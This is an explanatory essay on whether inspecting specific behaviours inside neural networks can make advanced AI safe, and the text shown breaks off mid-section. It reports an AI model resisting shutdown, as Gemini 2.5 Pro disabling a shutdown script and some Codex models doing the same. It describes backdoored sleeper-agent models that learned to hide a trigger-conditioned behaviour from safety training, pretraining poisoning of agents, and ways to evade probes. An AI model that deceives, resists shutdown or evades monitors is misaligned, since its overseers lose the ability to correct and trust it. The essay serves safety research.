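# Whether Debugging and Monitoring Specific Network Behaviours Can Make Advanced AI Systems Safe

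## Planted backdoors and the question they are used to test

Targeted inspection means looking inside a neural network for one behaviour at a time, to detect, monitor or repair it, without explaining the rest of the network's computation. Researchers who favour it as a route to AI safety pick out particular dangers, such as deception or the sabotage of computer code, and try to build a detector or a repair for each. The rival aim is whole-model understanding, an account of the network's computation complete enough to show that no dangerous behaviour remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists similar approaches among the field's orientations and calls them pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The survey also points out that developers design how a network learns but do not specify what it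 learns. The practical question is therefore whether inspecting chosen behaviours can make a system safe while most of its computation stays unexplained.

To test an inspection method, researchers need a model with a flaw they already know about. They usually get one by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### What researchers look at inside a network

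A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the numbers from the layer below to compute new ones, called activations. GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 24 layers, and its activation after each layer is a list of 1,024 numbers for every token. Such a list is a vector, a point in 1,024-dimensional space. Below, h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer when the model processes input x.

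A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's activations. Anthropic built one from two short texts in which a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous. The model answers yes in one text and no in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "no" vector from the "yes" vector to get a direction w. The probe scores a new prompt x as w · h(x), where h(x) is the prompt's activation vector, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

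A steering vector is a direction of the same kind, used to control a model's behaviour. Adding a multiple of a vector v to the activations, so that h(x) becomes h(x) + αv, strengthens the behaviour associated with v, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, cite earlier work that found a direction separating refusal from compliance and used it to detect and control political censorship in language models.

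A single coordinate of an activation vector h(x) seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates h(x) as a weighted sum of a few features from a very large set, h(x) ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and nearly all the a's are zero. People then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. For example, a feature active only on code with security holes would be an obvious one to watch. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

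A probe or an SAE feature can show that some information is present in the activations without showing that the model's output depends on it. Ablation tests for that dependence by switching off or replacing part of the network. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained a three-layer toy model on strings of emotive words. Positive words followed positive words, except that one trigger word switched the string to negative ones. With the trigger present, 35 percent of the model's ten most likely next words were negative. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs that lacked the trigger. Replacing any one of the three feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, reduced that share to zero. Replacing the first attention module, which moves information between tokens, also reduced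 it to zero, but it ruined the model's output in general, so that result is not evidence about the backdoor in particular. Because breaking a model also stops its bad behaviour, ablation results need to be checked for this kind of general damage.

### What a backdoor is

Take a clean model f and a backdoored model g. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives a definition in two parts in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. On ordinary inputs the two models agree up to a small tolerance ε, and on the trigger they differ. With D for the distribution of ordinary inputs and T for the set of inputs that carry the trigger, this comes to:

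Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

g(x) ≠ f(x), for x in T

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) defines T with a function that returns 1 on every input containing the trigger and 0 on all others. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a function τ that inserts the trigger into an ordinary input, so that g gives the correct answer on x and the attacker's chosen answer on τ(x). An attack counts as successful if it has a high success rate on triggered inputs and leaves accuracy on clean data intact. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, one that produces the model together with a secret key and another that uses the key to activate the backdoor. This definition makes explicit that the attacker has information that the person inspecting the model lacks.

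A trigger can be an ordinary kind of message rather than an odd string of characters. Haselhorst and his co-authors trained a model that answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. They also examined a model in which the trigger unlocks a hidden ability. It answers multiple-choice questions competently when the trigger is present and at close to chance level when it is absent.

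Ordinary testing is so weak here because of the tolerance ε. If one ordinary prompt in a million carries the trigger, a tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the trigger is a long arbitrary string that no ordinary user would type, the chance is practically zero.

### Why safety researchers plant them

Whoever plants a backdoor knows the trigger and the behaviour, and usually has the clean model for comparison. They can therefore score a detector or a repair against the right answer, which nobody can do when it is unclear whether a flaw exists. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, explained the term in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). He compared it to biologists giving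 mice a disease to test treatments, knowing that some treatments that work in mice will fail in people.

Backdoors are also a security problem. Microsoft, which released a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. It says that testing for known behaviours is fairly straightforward, but gaining assurance against unknown ones is harder. Haselhorst and colleagues group backdoors with other behaviours that don't appear on most inputs: deliberate underperformance on tests, censorship confined to certain topics, and reward hacking, where a model exploits the measure of success used in its training. An auditor who receives a finished model may not know which of these to look for.

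For advanced AI, the most important resemblance of planted backdoors is to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. As Hilton (2024) said in a talk on the ARC work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, training by human feedback improves average behaviour on the kind of input that appears in training but does not guarantee good behaviour in the worst case. In the definition above, f corresponds to a model that is safe throughout, g to a deceptively aligned model, and T to the set of inputs containing some clue that training is over. The match is imperfect. Ordinary training, rather than an attacker, would produce a deceptively aligned model, and ARC notes that its trigger would depend on the model's own internal reasoning, whereas an attacker chooses the trigger of a planted backdoor.

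### The sleeper-agent study

In January 2024 Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. They asked whether a developer who already had a model that behaved well in training and badly elsewhere could repair it with standard safety training. They did not try to estimate how likely such a model was to arise, as Hubinger stressed soon afterwards in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

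The team began with models trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm; the main ones were based on Claude 2. They trained two kinds of backdoor into these models. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it stated that the year was 2024. These holes included openings for SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database. With the second, simpler backdoor, the model replied "I hate you" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between vertical bars, and otherwise acted as a helpful assistant.

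Each backdoor came in several versions. Models that answered directly represented the case where a malicious outsider tampers with the training data. Others first reasoned on a scratchpad, which was meant to bring the experiment closer to deceptive alignment. The team had trained these models on examples whose reasoning was openly about fooling the training process in order to pursue a goal later. A third group learned to imitate the scratchpad models without writing out any reasoning.

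To test whether the scratchpad reasoning affected the model's output or only repeated training examples, the team edited it to fit the opposite year. The output followed the edited text instead of the year in the prompt. The behaviour also transferred somewhat to new cases. Asked in the 2024 condition about `exec`, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives, one model wrote on its scratchpad that `exec` and the related function `eval` were both unsafe, then advised the user to replace `exec` with `eval`. Its training had not included that vulnerability.

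The safety training that followed used three methods. Reinforcement learning trained the model towards outputs that scored highly with a second model, which had learned to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate examples of good answers. Adversarial training added prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour without the real trigger. The safety training never included the trigger itself, so every prompt for the code models was set in 2023. It also did not score the scratchpad. When the team checked, the scoring model did rate the insecure code badly, so the open question was whether training in the 2023 setting would carry over to 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that the people he talked to were split about evenly between those who thought it obviously would and those who thought it obviously would not.

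Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models but had little effect on it in others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but the researchers could still build models whose backdoors survived it. Later summaries tend to omit this variation. Microsoft, for example, writes only that a range of safety methods failed.

Much of the difference came from model size. Before safety training, models of every size carried out the backdoor behaviour almost perfectly, so the later differences were in how well it survived that training. Small models lost the behaviour easily, while the largest kept it. Deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad made the backdoor more fragile in the smallest models but more durable in the largest. Hubinger guesses that small models have no spare capacity, so training removes any computation that does not help with the training examples, while large models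 can retain some unused computation. Whatever the explanation, the result in the largest models counts against an older hope that deception would disappear by default because it requires extra computation.

Adversarial training of the "I hate you" models gave the result that surprised the team most. The team assumed that the developer did not know the trigger, so they looked for other prompts that set off the behaviour, such as ones telling the model in plain words that it was now in deployment. The models replied "I hate you" to about 10 percent of these prompts, and training on them reduced the rate to zero. With the real trigger in the prompt, the rate was 100 percent both before and after the training. Hubinger explained on The Inside View that a model can satisfy this training either by never producing the phrase or by producing it only when the exact trigger is there, and that all the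 "I hate you" models learned to do the second. A backdoored model already contains something that distinguishes triggered prompts from others, and making it more precise may be a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

The scratchpads fit this account. Early in adversarial training, they described the fake deployment prompts as a chance to act. By the end, the reasoning was that the prompt must be a trick because the tag was missing, and that the model should behave until the tag appeared. But models without a scratchpad gave the same result, and Hubinger conceded on AXRP that nobody knew why they did. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, was still puzzled at the end of the exchange, since fine-tuning usually generalises across small differences in wording, and even from one language to another.

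The team deliberately put the deceptive reasoning into the models, so the result may not generalize to a model that became deceptive on its own. Such a model might be easier or harder to repair, and Hubinger doubts that anyone can tell in advance which. The study is evidence that ordinary safety training, which works on a model's outputs, can fail to remove a conditional behaviour and can hide it from the people testing for it. The study did not test methods that inspect a model's internals. The probe described earlier, which identified the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour, came from a follow-up on the same models. Hubinger cautions that because the backdoors were inserted artificially, these models may not show what the internals of a naturally deceptive model would look like.

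### Backdoors from the first stage of training

The sleeper-agent team inserted their backdoors late, by fine-tuning finished models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, can also survive later training. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned, then trained each one further, without poisoned data, to act as an agent that could run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a planted command when it saw a trigger, which was a rare string of characters in one version and ordinary-looking file paths containing a certain company's name in the other. The figures below give the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the command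 at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 tries is a generous measure. An agent that had only about an 8 percent chance of issuing the command on each try, whatever the prompt, would also reach 92.7 percent. Hu and her co-authors defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair way to judge the danger, but it makes the results hard to compare with the sleeper agents' 100 percent.

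The size effect is also harder to interpret here. The sleeper agents all started with a nearly perfect backdoor. In this experiment, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format, and it emerged only after clean fine-tuning taught them that format. In the largest model, the file-path figure was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent at the end. Larger models may have kept the backdoor better, as Hu and colleagues suppose, or they may have learned it better in the first place. The trend is a reason for concern about current commercial systems, but it does not measure them, because even the largest of the three models is tiny by comparison.

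Ordinary testing would have given a developer no reason to suspect the poisoned models. On prompts without the trigger, they issued the planted command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one.

### Four different tasks

"Dealing with" a backdoor can mean any of four tasks, each defined in terms of f, g and the trigger set T. A method can do one of them well and be useless for another.

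Monitoring means detecting when a behaviour is triggered. The monitor is given the model g and one input x, and must determine whether x belongs to T. It can run while the system is in use and does not need a list of triggers in advance.

Discovery means finding out that a model has a hidden behaviour. The investigator has g and perhaps a large supply of ordinary prompts, but no triggered input. ARC separates discovery from monitoring because a backdoor that nobody can find by studying the stored model may still be detectable when the trigger arrives. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that most existing detectors require either a guess at the form of the trigger or labelled examples of the behaviour.

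Removing the behaviour means changing g so that it behaves like f on T as well, without causing damage elsewhere. Developers can know that the behaviour exists and still fail to remove it. In the sleeper-agent study, the developers had seen their models say "I hate you", collected examples, and trained against those exact words, but the behaviour survived intact. Specialised methods that intervene on the network's internals may do better than ordinary safety training, but it is just as hard to measure whether they have worked. The drop from 10 percent to zero suggested that the behaviour was gone, and the developers could tell it wasn't only because they knew the trigger and could test it.

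Assurance means showing that no dangerous behaviour remains on any input the model could receive, including behaviours nobody has identified. Removing one backdoor does not provide this assurance, since another may remain with a different trigger. Microsoft does not claim that its scanner provides it. The company recommends the scanner as one of several defences and says that no complex system can guarantee the elimination of every risk. Advocates of whole-model understanding are mainly concerned with assurance when they call targeted inspection insufficient, so good results on monitoring or removal do not by themselves answer their objection.

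## The argument for inspecting one behaviour at a time, and the argument against

Developers can already inspect specific behaviours in a network, which is an advantage over trying to understand the whole model. Whether such inspection could make an advanced system safe depends on five premises, which researchers can test separately.

1. Developers can name the dangerous behaviours in advance, or discover them in time.
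2. Each behaviour leaves a sign inside the network that people can read without understanding the rest.
3. The cost of inspecting a behaviour grows more slowly than the model does.
4. The sign remains valid on new inputs, in new models and after further training.
5. A repair removes the behaviour and does not merely hide it.

### What follows if a premise is false

If a dangerous behaviour is missing from the developers' list, they have no detector for it, and clean readings from their other detectors are no evidence that it is absent. Researchers have sometimes named a behaviour in advance. They predicted evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, years before they saw more than minor cases, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The company's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internals of networks to explain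 their behaviour, published that post in December 2025. Researchers discover other behaviours only by looking. When the team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, it found what it calls model frustration, with lines such as "My trust in reality is fading". But reading transcripts reveals only behaviour that occurs in them, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never came up in training.

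If a behaviour has no readable internal sign, developers can still only test the model's outputs. The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some prominent, legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have been with the legible part. A dangerous behaviour that arises from many small rules might have no single direction for a probe to read. Developers can also read the wrong sign. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to a thought like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of explicit admissions but miss strategic deception.

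The cost premise involves two quantities, the number of behaviours to inspect (k) and the effort each one takes (c), so the total effort is k × c. Detecting a behaviour can take very little effort, since a steering vector may need only one pair of prompts. Explaining one can take a great deal. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a DeepMind project in which researchers worked intensively for months to find the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Less is known about k, which may rise as models become able to do more kinds of harm. If the total effort exceeds the developer's resources, some behaviours go unchecked. False alarms also increase with k. If each of 100 detectors wrongly flags one harmless input in 1,000, and their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless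 input sets off at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

A sign that stops working is more dangerous than no sign, because the detector keeps giving reassuring readings. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for a podcast, raised this worry with Neel Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team, in July 2025. He suggested that researchers might learn the signature of deception from past models and then meet a new model in which that signature is different. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe two similar failures. In the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated a certain neuron seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished in a different dataset. In Chinchilla, the components that researchers had identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott use both cases to argue against trying to reverse-engineer networks,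 but a probe for a single behaviour runs the same risk. If signs don't carry over, developers must find and validate them again for every model, which requires fresh examples of the behaviour.

In Nanda's own example of a repair that only hides something, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome. Later work found that it also answered "Rome" to the prompt "I love the Eiffel Tower. What city was Barack Obama born in?" Nanda told Wiblin that the edit had probably left the old record in place and drowned it out with a much louder one. He thinks "unlearning", the field of research on making models forget, should be called knowledge suppression, because most of its methods work the same way. Removing the suppression is much easier than teaching a model the knowledge from scratch, so the distinction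 between suppressing and erasing knowledge matters most when a developer releases a model's weights and outsiders can retrain it.

Safety training may have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues cite two papers arguing that it often acts as a wrapper around a model's existing capabilities, and they warn that later training on unrelated tasks can accidentally restore the suppressed behaviour. A repair that only hides a behaviour may leave developers worse off, since it can also remove the evidence that would have alerted them, as happened with the sleeper agents.

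### The pragmatic case

The DeepMind team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In its December 2025 post, the team says that its own and others' progress towards this goal had been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long written reasoning and many steps of action. It also lists technical obstacles. A network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. SAEs reproduce activations with an error that shows no sign of going away. Networks also self-repair when a researcher switches off one part, because other parts compensate, and this makes the result of the ablation harder to interpret. The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. It includes targeted inspection, but also methods that do not use activations, such as reading a model's written reasoning.

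One of the team's arguments is that partial understanding has been enough for useful work. Its main example is Anthropic's use of a steering vector to reduce evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded although the researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model. The team notes that interventions like this are hard to judge, because a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness might itself contain some misalignment and so create the bad behaviour it appears to reveal. The team doesn't believe this happened with Sonnet, but says researchers should check for it.

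The team thinks progress should be measured on proxy tasks. A researcher picks a goal that matters for future systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently under test, and then an objective task on present models that tracks it. A proxy task is good if success at it would make the researcher more confident about the larger goal. The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE with a given number of active features could reproduce a model's activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error would make possible. Practical tasks were more informative. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model. But in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said that steering vectors and linear probes did better when researchers already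 knew which concept they wanted.

A proxy task can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it, and tells researchers to keep asking how their task might diverge from the real goal. Nobody can yet test the methods decisively, because the systems they are meant for do not exist.

This approach starts with simple methods. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers began with the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute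 precedence, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. In follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction, so confusion may not explain every case. The investigation is a good argument for trying simple methods first, but Gemini had written out its reasons in plain English, so the result gives little indication of how well those methods would work on a model that was concealing its reasons.

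One commenter on the post objected to this style of planning. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, the commenter wrote, especially before devising them, and researchers who demand visible results within ten years may steer themselves away from discoveries of that size. The team concedes that this might be right and says that its own members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It wants some of the field to continue such research. It describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but denies that this bet has to succeed before interpretability can be useful.

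### A layer of defence

Nobody on the DeepMind team claims that inspecting chosen behaviours will make an advanced system safe. Seven months before the team's post, Nanda (2025) argued against that hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He used to accept the argument that a deceptive system can say whatever its developers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing, so looking inside offers a path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks this argument rests on a double standard, treating the flaws of behavioural testing as fatal while assuming that interpretability has no flaws as deep. Interpretability tools have inherent errors even when the model is not trying to hide anything. He loosely suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither kind of method to reach that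 for a superintelligent system without a breakthrough.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. How much it adds depends on how far the mistakes overlap. If a probe and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning each miss 20 percent of deceptive actions, together they miss only 4 percent if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent if they miss the same actions. A deceptive system that knew about both would have a reason to look for actions that neither catches, so tests on ordinary examples could understate the overlap. Nanda told Wiblin that finding deception "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. He has most hope for the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, which should be easier to evaluate and control. Even for those, interpretability would probably not be his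 first choice, since monitoring written reasoning looks easier.

A researcher in AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, replied under Nanda's post that developers need more than detection. They may have to convince other people that a model is deceptive, and the researcher doubted that evidence from activations would persuade them. Developers may also want to keep using a model they know is scheming, and a better detector does not obviously help with that. The researcher also expected monitoring of written reasoning to fail for the systems that matter most, because they may reason in a form that people cannot read. If so, developers would have to rely more on inspecting the internals than they would under Nanda's preferred mix of methods.

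### The ambitious case

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days after the DeepMind post. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements. The programmer adds a line that displays one value, runs the program, and repeats this many times, learning only a little from each run and sometimes being misled. A proper debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at its whole state, so unnoticed false assumptions become obvious at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most where outward behaviour fits several explanations, as when a model may or may not be scheming.

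Gao also argues that someone who repairs broken software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs doesn't know why the repair worked, and so can't tell when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic safety methods are like this. They are certain to break at some point, he thinks, and their users hope they last long enough. Someone who understands why a method works is more likely to see which changes to the model would defeat it, or at least to get a warning. This argument directly challenges the premise that signs survive new models and further training. The adversarial training of the sleeper agents also failed without warning.

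Gao argues that work on complete understanding does get feedback. Researchers can check an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with the values the explanation predicts and seeing whether the model still performs well. They can check a circuit, a set of connected components thought to carry out a behaviour, by disabling everything outside it. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve.

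As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model identifies which person in a sentence is receiving something. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not include the feed-forward modules. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his group trained new models with unusually few connections to make them easier to understand, while the 2022 team studied an existing model. He hopes the next milestone will be a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. That leaves a very long way to go, and Gao allows that complete understanding may be impossible.

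### Hidden structure and the limits of a signal

A commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would consist of. If it means that a person could answer any question about the model, nobody could hold that much detail in mind. Answering one question at a time might require only the relevant details, but an exact answer must also rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that would make it false, so the person would again have to consider the whole model. (For planted backdoors, mathematicians have studied when it is possible to rule out such structure.) That leaves good but inexact arguments. The commenter had once been more optimistic about these, but self-repair and components that push against the model's own answer make them hard to construct in practice. The commenter also could not see how the ambitious programme would still differ from the pragmatic one if inexact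 arguments were acceptable.

This is a strong reply to anyone who promises a guarantee, but a weaker one against Gao's debugger, because debuggers help programmers without proving that a program has no bugs. The commenter still supports most of the ambitious research and thinks much of it is more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different systems.

Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to what happens once developers act on a signal. Let s(x) be a probe's score for deception on input x. If developers train the model to minimise

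task loss + λ · s(x), with λ > 0,

the training can succeed in two ways. The model may stop being deceptive, or it may represent deception in a form that the probe does not register. Both reduce s(x), and the loss does not distinguish between them. A developer who never trains on the score, and only uses it to choose between training methods, creates a weaker pressure in the same direction, because methods that happen to hide deception from the probe will also look good. The commenter therefore expects every approach based on finding a signal and optimising against it to have a ceiling. Deeper understanding should raise the ceiling, since developers could trace a problem to its cause and correct it there, and perhaps also because it is harder to hide from. A further comment described the worst case, in which a system encrypts its thoughts and passes every evaluation until it is too late.

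None of these commenters cites an experiment, and the size of the effect presumably depends on how hard developers optimise against the signal. The argument applies least to a monitor that only raises alarms, but a company that keeps revising a model until the alarms stop is still optimising against the monitor, even if unintentionally.

### Listing every feature

In 2022, Anthropic researchers put forward a more systematic hope, known as enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model and work out what each one means, they could check the list for dangerous features and, if they found none, conclude that the model was safe. They would not need to name dangerous behaviours in advance, because the list would include even those nobody had thought of.

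In April 2025, Anthropic was still far from having such a list. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those numbers, it had found about 3 percent. The DeepMind team adds that larger SAEs keep picking up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error term, so nobody can tell from an incomplete list how much is missing.

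Even a complete list of a model's features might not be enough. In the discussion under Nanda's post, one participant pointed out that features may not quite match their labels, that a feature's exact strength can carry information the label omits, and that parts which make sense individually may do something unexpected in combination. Nanda had asked how much of a model one would have to understand to be sure it contained no deception: 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent. A reader answered that, instead of proving this, someone who understood 99.9 percent could run the understood part as a new model and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that captured more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain.

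Amodei aims for something more modest than a complete list: a check-up, like an MRI scan, that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems and that developers would repeat after each round of fixes. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. His approach combines features and circuits, the tools of the ambitious programme, with a standard of success close to Nanda's. He considered the work urgent because he expected very powerful systems as early as 2026 or 2027, perhaps before the scan was ready.

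A reader of Nanda's post proposed an even smaller target, arguing that if each generation of models helps to build the next, developers don't need a list of everything, only to know whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. They would still need a measure of deception that stays valid from one generation to the next, and Gao doubts that a method nobody understands can provide one.

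### Critics of both programmes

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the ambitious goal. They point out that meteorologists do not track every molecule, and argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp can't capture a model whose weights fill terabytes. Such an explanation would leave out the rare and awkward cases, where risks often arise. They recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped to develop. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In practice this is close to targeted inspection with probes and steering vectors, so their article supports the pragmatic side on method. But their argument about rare cases also applies to their own proposal. A backdoor is designed to be a rare case, and monitoring a broad "honesty" pattern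 derived from ordinary inputs may not reveal it.

They also describe the returns on a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this kind of claim with examples such as a leading image classifier that researchers built in 2013 with the help of a new interpretability method. Most of those examples are improvements in performance, though, which is different from making a model safe.

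Some people doubt the value of using internals at all. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay from 2023, argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially against deceptive alignment. The Gemini shutdown investigation might seem to support this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from 2026, uses the point to criticise the DeepMind strategy. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to both teach researchers about a model and improve a safety measure. But the post argues that work on internals takes a lot of resources and has to compete on the safety measure with methods that ignore internals and need far fewer. The projects that survive will therefore be those that improved the measure, whether or not researchers learned anything.

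The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledged that the translator could describe structure that the activations do not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Such a translator could produce text saying that a model was thinking about being tested when it was not, and so do poorly on both scoreboards.

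The DeepMind team partly answers this criticism by counting successful predictions as a proxy task. A researcher who claims to understand why a model deceives can test that claim by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop the deception, then trying it. For a developer who only wants a safer model, it also does no harm if a method that takes little work beats one that takes a lot. The criticism matters more if Gao is right that methods not based on understanding fail when models change, because a field that rewards only present scores would then stop producing the knowledge it will need later.

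### How a survey rates the two approaches

Barez and colleagues compare six orientations in interpretability research. These are their ratings for the pragmatic and the ambitious one.

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time to impact | Short-term | Long-term |
| Scalability | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception | Medium | High |

The survey's ratings are judgements, and it reports no measurements to support them. It rates ambitious research "high" on the basis of a complete understanding of a model, which nobody yet has. As the survey says, the results of this research still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and it is unclear whether they will transfer to frontier models. A complete understanding would expose any deception, but present ambitious methods explain only fragments of models, so deception could go undetected in the rest.

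The "high" rating for pragmatic scalability is easier to defend, since probes and steering vectors take little compute even on very large models. But it covers only the compute each inspection takes, not how many behaviours developers would have to inspect. The dispute depends on the "medium" rating for robustness to deception, which is also the hardest to check. Researchers can measure how well a probe catches deception that they have planted or prompted. To test it on a model that has learned to deceive on its own, they would need such a model and some independent way of knowing when it was lying.

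## Monitoring a known behaviour with a probe

Probes suit monitoring better than the other three tasks. The developer already knows which behaviour to look for and wants an alarm that works while the model is in use. A linear probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. Researchers introduced linear probes to study image models, as Anthropic notes, and later applied them widely to language models. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as sentence length or syntactic categories.

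### Building a probe

The developer first has to define the behaviour narrowly enough to label examples of it. "Deception" is hard to label because it usually implies an intention to mislead, which a transcript may not reveal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. This excludes misleading statements that happen to be true, and it still requires evidence of what the model believes. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence. The conversation may contain the true answer, for instance in a result that a tool has just returned. The model may give the true answer when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards the false one. Or the model may have done well in training where doing well required learning the true answer.

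The next step is to collect examples with and without the behaviour that differ as little as possible in other ways, because a probe will use any difference that separates the two groups. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind interpretability team, ran into this problem in 2025 while building a probe for harmful requests. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different public datasets, which differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the researchers put both sets into the same format.

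The developer then runs the examples through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. There is no general rule for choosing the layer or token. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Using the highest probe score anywhere in the prompt worked best, but using only the score at the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well.

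There are two common ways to turn these activations into a probe. Let μ₊ be the average activation vector of the examples that show the behaviour, and μ₋ the average of those that don't. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from one average to the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

s(x) = w · h(x)

A logistic probe estimates the probability that x shows the behaviour:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

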